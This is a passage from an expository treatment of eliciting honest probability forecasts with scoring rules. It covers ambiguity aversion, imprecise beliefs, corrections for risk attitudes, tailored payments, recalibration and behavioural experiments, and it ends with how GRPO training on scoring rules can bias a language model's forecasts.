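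The coin decides which end of the range matters, and for each end the argument is the same as for an ordinary list.

When α is below 1, both ends of the range affect both bets. The designer then has two matching probabilities and two unknowns, and can solve for the range if α is known and isn't 0.5. To find α, Bose and Daripa construct a bet whose vagueness the designer controls. The designer draws two numbers, say 0.3 and 0.7, and offers a bet, telling the reporter only that the chance of winning lies between them. A reporter with α = 0.75 considers this as good as a known chance of 0.40, so their choices reveal α. The designer can combine the two parts by asking for α and both ends of the range at the start, then tossing a coin to decide which part to pay. The stated range has no effect if the coin picks the part about α, so the reporter has a strict incentive to state α honestly. Given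 an honest α, they also have a strict incentive to state the range honestly.

The model assumes that the same α applies to artificial bets and to bets in a person's own field, but the mechanism doesn't test this assumption. People may be cautious about an artificial bet with hidden odds but comfortable with vague odds in their own field, or the reverse.

Bose and Daripa also require the designer to pick the event or the complement before anyone learns whether the event happened, because a cautious reporter could otherwise use one bet to hedge the other. For example, the worst-case reporter with a range of 0.40 to 0.55 answers 0.40 and 0.45 if they think about each list separately. If they instead think about their overall chance of winning in each outcome, they see that answering 0.5 on both lists gives them a 62.5% chance whether the project succeeds or fails, while their honest answers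 guarantee only 62.1%. So they answer 0.5 twice, and because the sum is 1, they pass the complement check.

Healy raises the same problem for choice lists in general. If reporters dislike ambiguity but see no difference between a draw before the event and a draw after it, they can't also respect dominance in the way the proof requires. Drawing the row first, in a sealed envelope for instance, makes it more natural for reporters to consider each list separately, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

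### Why no score can reward an honest range

Bose and Daripa's reporters always know which of two bets they prefer, because α determines their preference. Someone else with a range of probabilities may have no such rule. Without one, they can't rank two bets if one is better at 0.40, the other is better at 0.55, and both probabilities are in their range. They will definitely prefer one report to another only if its expected score is at least as high at every probability in that range.

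For reporters like this, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no strictly proper scoring rule exists, and that a rule can be proper only if it pays the same for every forecast. With two outcomes, the curve G from the first section gives a short version of the argument. Suppose the designer allows the report "anywhere from 0 to 1". Its payment depends only on the outcome, so its expected payment is a straight line in p. For the rule to be proper, someone who holds that vague view must find this report at least as good as naming any single number p, when they evaluate both at p. Someone who is sure of p must find naming p at least as good as the vague report. So G(p), the expected score of an honest precise forecast, equals the vague report's expected payment at every p, which makes G a straight line. But the incentive for honest precise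 forecasts comes from the curvature of G. If G is straight, its tangents are all the same line and every report earns the same.

Singh and colleagues group this with several similar results. Seidenfeld and co-authors showed in 2012 that a real-valued, continuous scoring rule either fails to strictly reward honesty or scores precise forecasts better than some imprecise ones. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler added in 2015 that such trade-offs can reward false precision. Some philosophers conclude that the problem comes from the nature of imprecise belief, not from a defect in scoring rules.

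One response is to measure the vagueness instead of scoring the forecast. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) proposes incentive-compatible schemes that elicit how incomplete a person's beliefs are. Singh and colleagues instead involve the decision maker who will use the forecast. The decision maker has to resolve the vagueness before acting, so they can tell the reporter how they will do it and pay the reporter a share of the resulting payoff.

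Announcing a single decision method isn't enough to give the reporter a reason to prefer the true report. Suppose the decision maker chooses a number between 0 and 1 and earns its quadratic score. If they announce that they will guard against the worst case, they will choose 0.5 for a reported range of 0.40 to 0.55, a range of 0.30 to 0.60, or a precise report of 0.5. The reporter earns the same from all three, so the true one has no advantage. Singh and colleagues prove that honesty is never strictly best under an announced method that respects unanimity, which means the method never overrules a preference shared by every probability in the range.

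Their solution is to keep the exact method secret until after the report. The decision maker announces only that they will draw a weight λ at random, then act on the probability λl + (1 − λ)h, where l and h are the ends of the reported range. If the reporter applies the same weight to their own range when valuing their pay, a false range will lead to the wrong action for almost every λ, so only the true range does best for all of them. The decision maker also needs enough possible actions to tell one range from another. The mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall could not elicit a range this way, because many different ranges lead to the same choice.

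The incentive in this example is small. A reporter with a range of 0.40 to 0.55 who hides all their uncertainty by reporting a precise 0.475 loses 0.15²/12 on average, or about 0.002 of a point. With $100 at stake, that is about 19 cents.

The proposal also makes the demanding assumption that reporters will value their own income by a weighting that the decision maker has drawn. A paid expert might instead keep judging everything by the worst case. If so, the expert with a range of 0.40 to 0.55 does best by reporting exactly 0.5 as both the lowest and the highest probability, and the decision maker will mistake a vague belief for a precise one.

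## Measuring the reporter and correcting the report

Choice lists and prize draws change the reporter's task so that attitudes to money matter less. A designer can instead keep the ordinary quadratic score, find out how a particular reporter shades their answers, and undo the shading. If the reporter has exponential utility with a known θ, the distortion formula gives the odds they believe directly from the report:

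p / (1 − p) = r / (1 − r) × e^(θ(2r − 1)).

Suppose an analyst reports 0.64, which is odds of 1.78 to 1. If θ = 0, the belief is also 0.64. If θ = 1, the designer multiplies the odds by 1.32 and gets a belief of about 0.70. If θ = 2, the multiplier is 1.75 and the belief is about 0.76. (The analyst who believed 0.75 earlier also reports 0.64 after rounding, which accounts for the difference of 0.01.)

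The correction also magnifies errors from careless answers. With θ = 2, reports of 0.50 and 0.55 come from beliefs of 0.50 and 0.60, so a slip of 0.05 in the report becomes an error of 0.10 in the corrected belief.

### Questions with known odds

The designer can find the right correction without assuming any particular utility function. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, had people forecast events with known chances under the same scoring rule as the real questions. If someone reports 0.64 when the known chance is 0.75, the designer treats that person's report of 0.64 on a real question as a belief of 0.75.

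The real questions were about shares on the Amsterdam exchange. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues explain in *Appendix D. Experimental Instructions* that participants saw a chart of a share price from January to June of an unnamed past year, then gave the probability that the price on 31 December was in a marked range. After 100 of these questions, they answered 20 about a roll of two ten-sided dice, such as whether the result would be between 1 and 25. Both parts used the same payoff table. The dice answers were clearly distorted, with 93 participants answering exactly 50% about three times as often as they should have.

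Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, show how to draw a curve of one person's reports against known chances and use it to correct later reports. Each of their 21 students made nine choices, at known chances from 10% to 90%, from a menu of 21 gambles with the same payments as reports of 0%, 5%, 10% and so on. Each choice therefore showed what the student would report at that chance. One student's choices corresponded to a report of 62.5% when the chance was 60%, and 77.5% when it was 70%. A report of 70% is halfway between the two, so Sonnemans and Offerman read it as 65%. The same student's curve was flat from 90% to 100%, so Sonnemans and Offerman read a report of 100% as 95%, the middle of that range. They excluded three students whose curves fell at some point, because a higher report could then mean a lower belief.

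The students watched series of coin tosses and estimated the chance that each series came from a false coin, which tended to repeat its last result. The correction hardly changed their average report, which went from 60.8% to 60.3%. Individual students' reports shifted by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and one student's shifted by about 10. However, the most anyone could earn from one question was 1.25 guilders, about 56 US cents, so the result is weak evidence about an expert with hundreds of dollars at stake.

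The corrected number is a matching probability, like the switching point on a choice list. If someone gives the same report for a share price as for a known 75% chance, they are indifferent between a bet on the share price and a lottery with a 75% chance. The correction therefore removes the effects of curved utility and of weighting known chances, but not the effect of any dislike of unknown odds.

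The complement check for choice lists can't detect that dislike here. Under the quadratic score, reporting 0.64 for an event brings the same payments as reporting 0.36 for its complement, so the two answers always add up to 1. A designer can instead check whether the probabilities of two separate price ranges add up to the probability of the combined range. A reporter with θ = 2 who gives each range a 0.20 chance will report 0.33 for each but only 0.45 for the two combined. Correcting the reports restores 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40. Offerman and colleagues found that their correction reduced such violations but did not eliminate them. The remaining violations must have another source, such as attitudes to unknown odds or beliefs that don't add up.

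The questions with known odds should also carry the same payment as the real ones. Offerman and colleagues paid one group for a single randomly drawn question, worth up to €20, and paid others for all 120 questions, worth up to 17 cents each. Someone with exponential utility and θ = 2 for a €20 question has θ = 1/60 for a 17-cent question. If they think about their total earnings, none of their reports on the 17-cent questions will move by more than 0.002. Sonnemans and Offerman note that people may not add up their earnings this way. A designer who uses low-paying dice questions to correct a high-paying forecast is therefore making an untested assumption about how the reporter responds to the size of the payment.

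### Estimating attitudes and beliefs together

Experts may not have time for a long series of dice questions, and the designer may not be able to reproduce the real payment. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) used choices between lotteries instead. In the week before the 2008 US presidential election, 140 students each made 45 choices between lotteries with known odds and prizes of up to $100. They also gave probabilities for several events under either the quadratic or the linear rule, with the same top payment.

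Andersen and colleagues then estimated risk attitudes and beliefs together. For any candidate risk attitude and belief, their model gives the probability of each lottery choice and each report from 0% to 100%. It assumes that people are more likely to choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. The estimates are the values that make the observed answers most probable. Because the lotteries have known odds, the lottery choices mainly determine the estimated risk attitude. Given that attitude, the reports determine the estimated belief.

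| Event | Average report | Estimated belief under expected utility | Estimated belief with probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama wins the presidency | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| The popular-vote margin is at least 5 points | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| The popular-vote margin is at least 10 points | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

For the presidency, the estimate depended more on which model was used for the correction than on whether the reports were corrected. The model with probability weighting fitted the lottery choices significantly better. Prediction market prices implied that Obama had about an 85% chance that week, but this doesn't show which estimate is closer to what the students believed.

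This method also shows how uncertainty about risk attitudes affects the estimated belief. In an illustration for the 5-point margin, the standard error of the belief fell from 0.079 to 0.054 when Andersen and colleagues treated the risk attitudes as known exactly. One would expect a drop, because treating an estimated attitude as known makes the belief look more precise than it is. The exact figures deserve some caution, though, because the illustration's central estimate was 0.73, while their main results give 0.62 for the same event.

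The lottery choices can even come from different people drawn from the same population. This is convenient for studying a group, but the group's average attitude may differ greatly from that of the one analyst whose forecast an investor needs.

### Tailoring the payment

A designer who knows the reporter's utility can adjust the payments beforehand, so that the report needs no correction. For exponential utility, Liu and Saona convert a score s between 0 and 1 into the payment

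−(1/θ) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−θ))s].

Putting this payment into the utility function −e^(−θz) gives −1 + (1 − e^(−θ))s, which is linear in the score s. A reporter with that θ therefore maximizes expected utility by maximizing the expected score, so honest reporting is optimal if the score is proper. The payment still ranges from 0 to 1.

With θ = 2, a top payment of $100 and the quadratic score, an honest report of 0.75 pays $83.20 if the project succeeds and $23.76 if it fails. A report of 0.5 pays $52.28 either way. This analyst values the honest report as much as a certain $60.62, and so no longer prefers to report 0.5.

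Liu and Saona also interpret the adjusted payment as the amount this reporter would accept in place of a lottery ticket, such as $83.20 for a 93.75% chance of $100. Giving the reporter the ticket itself would create the same incentives without the designer needing to know θ. Tailoring the payment is therefore most useful when the designer has a good measurement of θ but doubts that the reporter will reduce the two-stage lottery to a single overall chance of winning.

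Tailoring the payments to a wrong measurement can do more harm than leaving them alone. Suppose the designer tailors them to θ = 2, but the analyst is risk-neutral and believes the probability of success is 0.75. Raising the report from 0.75 to 0.95 increases the payment for success by $16.01 and reduces the payment for failure by $19.36. Because the analyst thinks success is three times as likely as failure, the exaggeration raises expected pay from $68.34 to $75.51. A report of about 0.95 maximizes the analyst's expected pay.

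Here are the best reports for a belief of 0.75 under the ordinary quadratic payments and two tailored versions:

| Reporter's actual θ | Ordinary payments | Tailored to θ = 1 | Tailored to θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Using ordinary payments for the most cautious reporter causes an error of 0.11, while tailoring the payments to θ = 2 for a risk-neutral reporter causes an error of 0.20. Correcting the report afterwards is somewhat safer than tailoring the payments in this example. A designer who used ordinary payments and wrongly assumed θ = 2 would convert the risk-neutral analyst's report of 0.75 into 0.89, an error of 0.14.

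Even with tailored payments, a report still reflects any probability weighting by the reporter. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (Carvalho, 2015) shows how a designer who knows the weighting function can recover the belief from such a report.

### Paying a cautious reporter to do research

Liu and Saona also look for the honest rule that makes a reporter willing to bear the highest research cost, when θ is known and every payment must lie between a fixed minimum and maximum. They find that, with two outcomes, the designer needs only two pairs of payments, one for reports below the reporter's starting belief and one for reports above it. The best payments depend on the starting belief and θ, but not on what the research might find.

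Suppose the analyst starts with a belief of 0.25, has θ = 2, and can do research that will move the belief to 0 or 0.50 with equal chances. If payments must lie between $0 and $100, the best rule is:

| Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | $0 | $100 |
| 0.25 or above | $100 | $42.95 |

The analyst would do research costing up to $26 under this rule, compared with $10 under the quadratic score tailored to θ = 2. But every report on the same side of 0.25 earns the same, so the designer learns only whether the research raised or lowered the belief. A designer who wants an exact probability has to accept a weaker incentive to do the research.

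Two rules that motivate a risk-neutral analyst equally well can also differ greatly once the designer tailors them. Before tailoring, the rule above pays $66.67 in place of the $42.95. Another rule is the same except that it pays $66.67 less whenever the event doesn't happen, whatever the report. This difference can't affect a risk-neutral analyst's decision to do research, so under either rule research is worth doing at a cost of up to $16.67. After tailoring to θ = 2, that limit rises to $26 under the first rule but falls to about $10 under the second. Research is worth more to a cautious analyst under the first rule because it ensures that they never end up with nothing, whereas under the second they may still get nothing even after research.

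The stronger incentive is expensive. If the analyst does the research, the designer pays about $86 on average under the first tailored rule and about $34 under the second. Liu and Saona limit each payment but don't try to minimise the total.

### When the measured attitude is wrong

Healy warns that a risk attitude measured in one context is often almost useless for predicting behaviour in another, because risk aversion varies with the stakes, the subject of the decision, and whether people treat gains and losses alike. Any single number for risk aversion also depends on an assumed functional form.

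Measured risk aversion can vary even within one experiment. Andersen and colleagues estimated relative risk aversion of 0.49 at prizes of $25 and 0.81 at $100. In *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre found that removing some rows from a standard choice list made people appear less risk-averse. In *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, Belzil and Jagelka (2025) estimate that ignoring inattention in one common task biases the median person's measured risk aversion by 50%. If the designer measured risk aversion as θ = 2 but the real value could be between 1 and 3, a report of 0.64 could mean a belief anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80.

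The objection applies most strongly to estimating θ from a set of lotteries and using it to tailor the payment for a business forecast, and less strongly to questions with known odds, such as the dice questions. Healy advises anyone who wants to predict a particular risky decision to present that decision itself. The dice questions come close to this because they use the same payoff table as the forecast, can use the same stakes, and differ only in the source of the uncertainty.

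A designer who can't measure θ precisely can still give a range for the reporter's belief, as Andersen and colleagues suggest. If θ is between 0 and 2, a report of 0.64 implies a belief between 0.64 and 0.76, and a report of 0.90 implies one between 0.90 and 0.98. Such a range is enough for any decision that would be the same for every belief within it.

The range is only as reliable as the set of models used to calculate it. For Obama's victory, expected utility gave a belief of 0.80 and probability weighting gave 0.93, so a range based on expected utility alone could easily have been too narrow. A designer should calculate the belief under every model they can't rule out and keep the widest range. The belief can still fall outside that range if the reporter has outside stakes, because neither lotteries nor dice questions measure them.

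### Learning from resolved questions

If the reporter has already forecast many events with known outcomes, the designer can correct new reports without measuring the reporter's preferences. Suppose that events to which an analyst gave a probability of 0.64 happened 75% of the time. The designer can then treat the analyst's next report of 0.64 as 0.75. This method, called recalibration, works the same way for a person or an AI system because it requires no theory of what the reporter wants.

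Few reporters give the same number often enough for the designer to correct each number separately. A common solution is to fit a curve to all the past forecasts at once, such as

logit(corrected probability) = a + b × logit(report),

with a and b chosen to fit the outcomes. If the reporter has accurate beliefs and θ = 2, b will be a little under 2 for most reports. Like any correction made afterwards, the curve can't separate beliefs that all led to the same report.

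Recalibration estimates how often events happen, which may differ from what the reporter believes. The overconfident reporter with θ = 2 described earlier assigns a probability of 0.95 to events that happen 83% of the time, but reports 0.83 because of risk aversion. Recalibration leaves the 0.83 unchanged because it already matches the frequency. Undoing the risk aversion changes it to 0.95, which is the reporter's belief but a worse forecast. An investor will therefore usually prefer to recalibrate, while a researcher studying overconfidence needs to recover the belief.

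The method needs a lot of data. If 100 past events had reports near 0.64 and 75 of them happened, the corrected probability would be 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.04. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take nearly 1,900 events. Fitting one curve to all the reports takes fewer events, provided the curve has the right shape.

The correction also works only if the distortion stays the same. Suppose a designer fits a correction curve to the reports of an analyst with accurate beliefs and θ = 2, then halves the top payment. The analyst's θ falls to 1, and a belief of 0.75 now produces a report of 0.68, which the old curve turns into 0.81. If the analyst instead learns how scoring rules work and reports 0.75 honestly, the old curve turns it into 0.89. The designer should therefore test the curve on recent questions not used to fit it, and collect new data whenever the payment, the kind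 of question or the reporter's outside interests change.

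## How people respond to these mechanisms in experiments

A mechanism that rewards honesty in theory may still fail in practice, because people may not follow the decision model that the proof assumes. To test this, an experimenter has to know what people believe, or they can't tell false reports from honest ones. The simplest way to know this is to tell people the probability and then ask them to report it.

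### Reporting a number from the screen

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) ran this test with students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a random draw selected either a red or a blue urn. Students saw the chance that the urn was red, such as 3 in 10, and moved a slider to report that chance. The binarized rule then turned the report into a chance of winning $8.

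Danz and colleagues told all the students that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning. Other information varied between groups of about 60 students. The full-information group read how the prize draw worked and saw their chance of winning for each urn as they moved the slider. A second group also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third group read the description of the draw but saw no numbers, and a fourth got neither the description nor the numbers.

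The table gives the percentage of reports that differed from the stated probability. The last column covers only probabilities other than one half.

| What students saw | All reports | Probability of one half | Other probabilities | Moved toward one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 |
| Full information and calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 |
| Description only | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 |
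| No description or numbers | 21.7 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 5.8 |

Both groups that saw their chances of winning gave more false reports than the two groups that didn't, although the calculator seemed to help. In the full-information group, 85% of participants gave at least one false report, and the average false report was off by 0.167. Slips with the slider explain only a small part of this. If reports within 5 percentage points count as truthful, the rate of false reports for probabilities other than one half falls from 52.8% to 40.6%.

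The incentive to report truthfully was weak. A report that was off by 0.167 lowered the chance of winning the $8 prize by 2.8 percentage points, which is worth 22 cents. Each of these answers had a 1 in 15 chance of counting for payment, so the expected loss was about 1.5 cents. But the group that saw no numbers faced the same incentive and reported the truth far more often.

Danz and colleagues call a mechanism behaviorally incentive compatible if its incentives lead people to report truthfully in practice. They propose two minimum conditions. Telling people about the incentives should make them more truthful, and most people who choose directly among the payments should pick the one that is best in theory. The binarized rule failed the first condition in this experiment.

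Another group of 60 students started with no numbers and learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. With this feedback, their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two. For probabilities other than one half, most of the increase came from reports that moved toward the nearer extreme, which rose from 15.4% to 27.5%. Reports that moved toward the centre rose from 3.1% to 8.7%. This breakdown, from Danz and colleagues' own paper, gives little support to their interpretation of the rise as growing bias toward the centre.

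Copying a number from the screen is an odd task, so people may suspect a trick. Danz and colleagues therefore also had students work out the chance of red for themselves after seeing one or two balls drawn from the urn. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and the extremes, 11.6% of reports in the full-information group were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% in the group without numbers.

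### The appeal of 75% either way

Under the binarized rule, a report of 0.5 gives a 75% chance of winning whichever urn is drawn. A student who has been told that the probability of one urn is 0.8 has a better overall chance, 84%, if they report 0.8, but they have to combine the chances for the two urns to see that. One student kept answering 50% "because you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways".

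Another student wrote that they were risk-averse and so mostly stayed near 50%. Across the whole group, however, risk aversion did not predict false reports or a pull toward the centre. Danz and colleagues measured it with choices between sure amounts of money and lotteries. The lack of correlation fits the theory that paying in chances makes this kind of risk aversion irrelevant. Participants could still have been cautious about the chances themselves, and choices about money might not detect that.

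Danz and colleagues use the differences between groups to estimate what caused false reports at probabilities other than one half. They attribute 38% to the task itself, because that share remained when students saw no numbers. Another 25% disappeared when students had the calculator, so they attribute these to a failure to combine the two chances. The remaining 37% came from something else about the incentives, such as a wish to hedge. The 25% is probably too low, because the calculator seemed to help mainly students who did well on a short test of reflective thinking. Some of the others may have had the calculator and still not combined the chances.

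To test the second condition, Danz and colleagues removed the forecasting question. They asked 162 people to choose one of 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each with a red and a blue ticket, that offered the same chances of winning as the binarized rule. People knew that the red ticket had a 20% or 30% chance of being the one that counted. When the chance was 20%, 50.6% of people chose a pair that matched a report too close to one half, and 19.8% chose one that matched a report too close to zero, so at most 29.6% chose the best pair. When the chance was 30%, the same calculation gives at most 43.2%.

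This test is demanding because nobody told these people which choice was best, and choosing the pair next to the best one lowered the chance of winning by only one percentage point. Still, it shows that most people don't find the honest answer from the numbers alone. Danz and colleagues also tested the quadratic score online with money payments, where 39.2% of reports were false when participants had information about the incentives and 25.6% were false when they didn't. Risk aversion didn't predict false reports there either, although in theory it should when people are paid in money.

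### A different conclusion about men and women

Distorted reports can change the result of a study that uses them. Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found in 2007 that men chose to compete in a tournament more often than equally capable women, partly because the men were more confident of winning. Danz and colleagues repeated the study online with students from the University of California, Santa Barbara. Participants added two-digit numbers and chose between payment per correct answer and a four-person tournament. They then reported their chance of each rank under the binarized rule, and half of them saw the numerical incentives.

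Without the numbers, women put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points lower than men with similar performance did. With the numbers, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. Taking these beliefs into account cut the gap between men and women in tournament entry from 26 points to 15 in the first group, but in the second group the gap went from 36 points to 38. A researcher with only the second group's data would have concluded that confidence did not contribute to the gap in tournament entry.

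The analysis included only 74 people in one group and 68 in the other. The two confidence gaps differ by 11 points, with a standard error of about 8, so chance could explain the difference. The gap in tournament entry also differed by 10 points between the groups, even though participants had made that choice before anyone asked about their beliefs. A later study of 263 people by Maria Recalde and Vesterlund, which Danz and colleagues cite, better supports the first group's result. It paid participants for guessing their rank correctly, and confidence again explained part of the gap in entry.

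### Listening to pairs

A false report doesn't show whether it was deliberate or a mistake. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, had students at Ohio State University answer 11 questions both alone and in pairs. Partners had to submit the same number and could discuss it by text, so a student who wanted to misreport would usually have to explain why. The students faced a choice list, the binarized rule, or no information about the formula.

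Two of the easiest questions asked for the chance of drawing red from a jar with 12 red marbles out of 20, and the chance of heads on a fair coin. Most students answered correctly even when they worked alone:

| Correct answers when working alone (%) | Choice list | Binarized rule | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar (60%) | 91.7 | 96.6 | 92.1 |
| Coin (50%) | 91.5 | 84.8 | 93.7 |

Two people independently read the chats and looked for pairs that stated a belief and then submitted something else. They found 8 such pairs out of 61 under the binarized rule, 3 out of 61 with the choice list and none out of 31 without information. Only one of the eight pairs did so on an easy question. The counts depend on the coding, since another version of the slides, by Healy, lists one pair under each of the two mechanisms.

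Pairs under the binarized rule experimented with the payment display more often, usually when they had little idea of the answer. One pair had to judge how likely students at another university were to know the capital of Australia. They started at 90% and moved to 100%, further from the centre, after noticing that 100% gave the highest chance of winning if the students were right. They ignored the lower chance of winning if the students were wrong.

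Ordinary mistakes were much more common. When a question required updating a probability after two draws, more than 90% of pairs got it wrong under every mechanism. In an abstract for a University of Queensland seminar, Healy concludes that people are prone to mistakes and often don't form a precise belief, and that neither mechanism is clearly better.

Working in pairs may itself make people more honest. Healy and Kagel also tried the linear rule, which is not proper and rewards extreme reports. For the jar, reporting 100% raises the chance of winning from 52% to 60%, yet 89.8% of students working alone reported 60%, and so did every pair. For the coin, where every report gives the same chance of winning, 20.3% of students working alone gave a wrong answer, but no pair did. The chats may therefore understate how often a lone reporter would deliberately distort an answer. They also leave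 out silent agreements, such as a pair who both entered 75% for the coin without discussing it.

The linear-rule result also makes honest reports weak evidence that a payment formula works. Most of these students reported honestly even when the formula rewarded something else, either because they disliked lying or because they paid little attention to the formula.

### Why the results differ

Healy and Kagel then repeated the Pittsburgh task online, with about 100 American adults in each group and their own screens, and did not reproduce the Pittsburgh result. They conclude that the result is sensitive to the interface. They ask audiences not to say that the Pittsburgh paper fails to replicate, because they changed several things at once:

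- Participants typed a number instead of moving a slider. A slider makes small errors more likely, but all the Pittsburgh groups used one, so it can't by itself explain why the groups differed.
- The Pittsburgh screen showed the stated probability in small type, near payment figures that changed as the slider moved. Healy and Kagel suspect that the figures distracted people. This would explain why students did better when the figures were missing.
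- Healy and Kagel rescaled the binarized rule to match the expected payment from a choice list. On the question about Australia's capital, a report of 50% secured a chance of about 43% under their version, compared with 75% in Pittsburgh. A guaranteed 43% may be less tempting.
- The instructions, the pictures of the task and the calculators also differed, as did the participants themselves.

Reports on the easy questions in the pairs experiment also had little distance to move toward 0.5, because the answers were 0.5 and 0.6. In Pittsburgh, students with full information moved their reports an estimated 29% of the way to 0.5 when the probability was 0.2 or 0.8, and 15% of the way when it was 0.3 or 0.7. A similar shift from 0.6 would be hard to notice.

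Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the Pittsburgh data and confirmed the bias toward the centre. This makes an error in the original analysis unlikely, but a reanalysis can't test whether the bias would appear with a different screen. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment in which people at a conference would forecast UK National Lottery results with or without information about the binarized rule. Lehmann planned for 140 participants, but only 8 took part, far too few to draw a conclusion.

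The most likely explanation is that live payment figures can distract or tempt people on some screens. In their review of the experimental evidence, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) go further and conclude that the incentives in the most popular elicitation methods discourage truthful reports. The Ohio results make that hard to accept as a general rule. However, both teams found that people did well on easy questions without seeing the formula.

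### Paid and unpaid answers

In *Belief Elicitation*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) tested whether paying for accuracy helps by comparing unpaid answers with five incentivised methods in a two-player game. They couldn't observe the players' true beliefs, so they checked whether the reported probabilities added up and whether those probabilities predicted what the players and their opponents did. Danz and colleagues list this study among those in which incentives improved on unpaid answers.

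Other evidence is less favourable to incentives. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) reviewed the literature and found that complex methods with good theoretical properties did not systematically beat simply asking people what they believe. The reviewers usually prefer simpler paid methods, but they note that few studies have tested them. According to 190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that unpaid answers were at least as good as those from complex methods. The binarized rule did poorly with participants at every level of numeracy.

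These findings partly conflict because the tasks differ. The online comparison, like the Pittsburgh experiment, gave people enough information to work out the right probability. Such a task can show that a payment formula confuses people, but it provides little evidence about whether payment would make an analyst spend a day on research. The Pittsburgh group without numbers also had a financial incentive, because those students knew that accuracy could win them $8.

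Another test is whether people act on the beliefs they report. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, surveyed laboratory studies and concluded that elicited beliefs are meaningful despite some problems. In an experiment by Pedro Rey-Biel, summarized by Healy, people with three possible moves chose the best reply to their stated beliefs 69.4% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had chosen at random. But in 14 games of the same size, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker found that the beliefs implied by people's moves did not match the ones they stated.

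The participants in the Pittsburgh and Ohio experiments were mainly students and online volunteers, playing for a few dollars. Professional forecasters may find it easier to combine two chances, but they may also have more money at stake and more reason to hedge. Neither experiment shows which effect would be larger.

### How much of the formula to show

Healy and Kagel recommend using a choice list, explaining it only in the instructions, and telling people that answering truthfully maximises their expected earnings. Healy also suggests an optional pop-up window for anyone who wants to see the details again. The Pittsburgh results support keeping payment figures off the screen where people answer. Students who read only a description of the draw gave false reports 24.5% of the time, not significantly more than students who read nothing about it.

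Withholding the formula altogether is harder to defend. Danz and colleagues found that it produced the most accurate reports, but they are uneasy about it because incentives are supposed to give people a reason to tell the truth. Reporters who can't see the formula have to trust the designer's statement that honesty is in their interest. That statement is true only under certain assumptions. It is false for an analyst with a large enough outside stake, who can't check it without the formula.

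Secrecy is also unlikely to last. Only one of the 60 Pittsburgh students who saw no formula asked for it afterwards, but they were playing for $8. An expert negotiating a contract will want to know how the fee works. Forecasters who are paid after every question can also learn from their payments without asking. In the Pittsburgh feedback group, the rate of false reports took four rounds to reach that of the full-information group.

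A better compromise is to give the whole formula in the instructions, with worked examples, and to leave payment figures off the answer screen. The designer should explain why honest reporting is best for the reporter and which outside interests would change that. For a series of questions, it also makes sense to wait until the end to show reporters their individual payments, if they agreed to this beforehand. Anyone who wants to check the incentives could use a calculator that shows the overall chance of winning, since showing the two chances separately encourages people to hedge.

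Danz and colleagues also suggest asking for less precision, so that a wrong answer costs more. Suppose a designer only needs to know whether a probability is above 0.4, and the reporter believes it is 0.6. Under the binarized quadratic rule, reporting 0.4 lowers the chance of winning an $8 prize by 4 percentage points, or 32 cents on average. If the designer instead offers a single choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known 40% chance, choosing the lottery lowers the chance of winning by 20 points, or $1.60 on average. The reporter also has only two options to compare and can easily see which is better.

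## What a language model responds to when it gives a forecast

Researchers running the experiments with students could assume that people prefer $8 to nothing, but nobody can assume the same of a language model. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that it is hard to justify assuming a particular utility function for a model, and hard to offer a model a credible reward in a simulated task.

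A scoring rule can still shape a model's forecasts when it is used as the training objective, described in the prompt as a reward, or used to choose among finished systems. Even if the rule is strictly proper, its guarantees depend on how it is used.

### The score as a training objective

In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the developer samples several forecasts from the model for a question that has already resolved. The algorithm scores each forecast and adjusts the model's parameters to make those with above-average scores more likely. This can reward luck on a single question. If an event with a 0.3 chance happens, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.99 and a forecast of 0.3 scores only 0.51, so the adjustment makes the overconfident forecast more likely.

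Over thousands of questions, the luck should average out. The score depends only on the number given and the outcome, not on anyone's belief, so in training, properness means that the number with the best average score is the frequency of such events, given the information in the question. Properness doesn't guarantee that this number also fits the model's other choices.

The algorithm can undo even this guarantee. The original version of GRPO takes the difference between each forecast's score and the group average, then divides it by the spread of scores in the group. For an event with a 0.3 chance and two sampled forecasts, 0.3 and 0.1, the accurate forecast scores 0.32 higher if the event happens and 0.08 lower if it doesn't, which averages to 0.04 higher. Dividing by the spread makes these two differences equal in size. The forecast of 0.1 scores higher 70% of the time, so training now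 pushes the model towards 0.1 and eventually towards 0, as the linear rule would.

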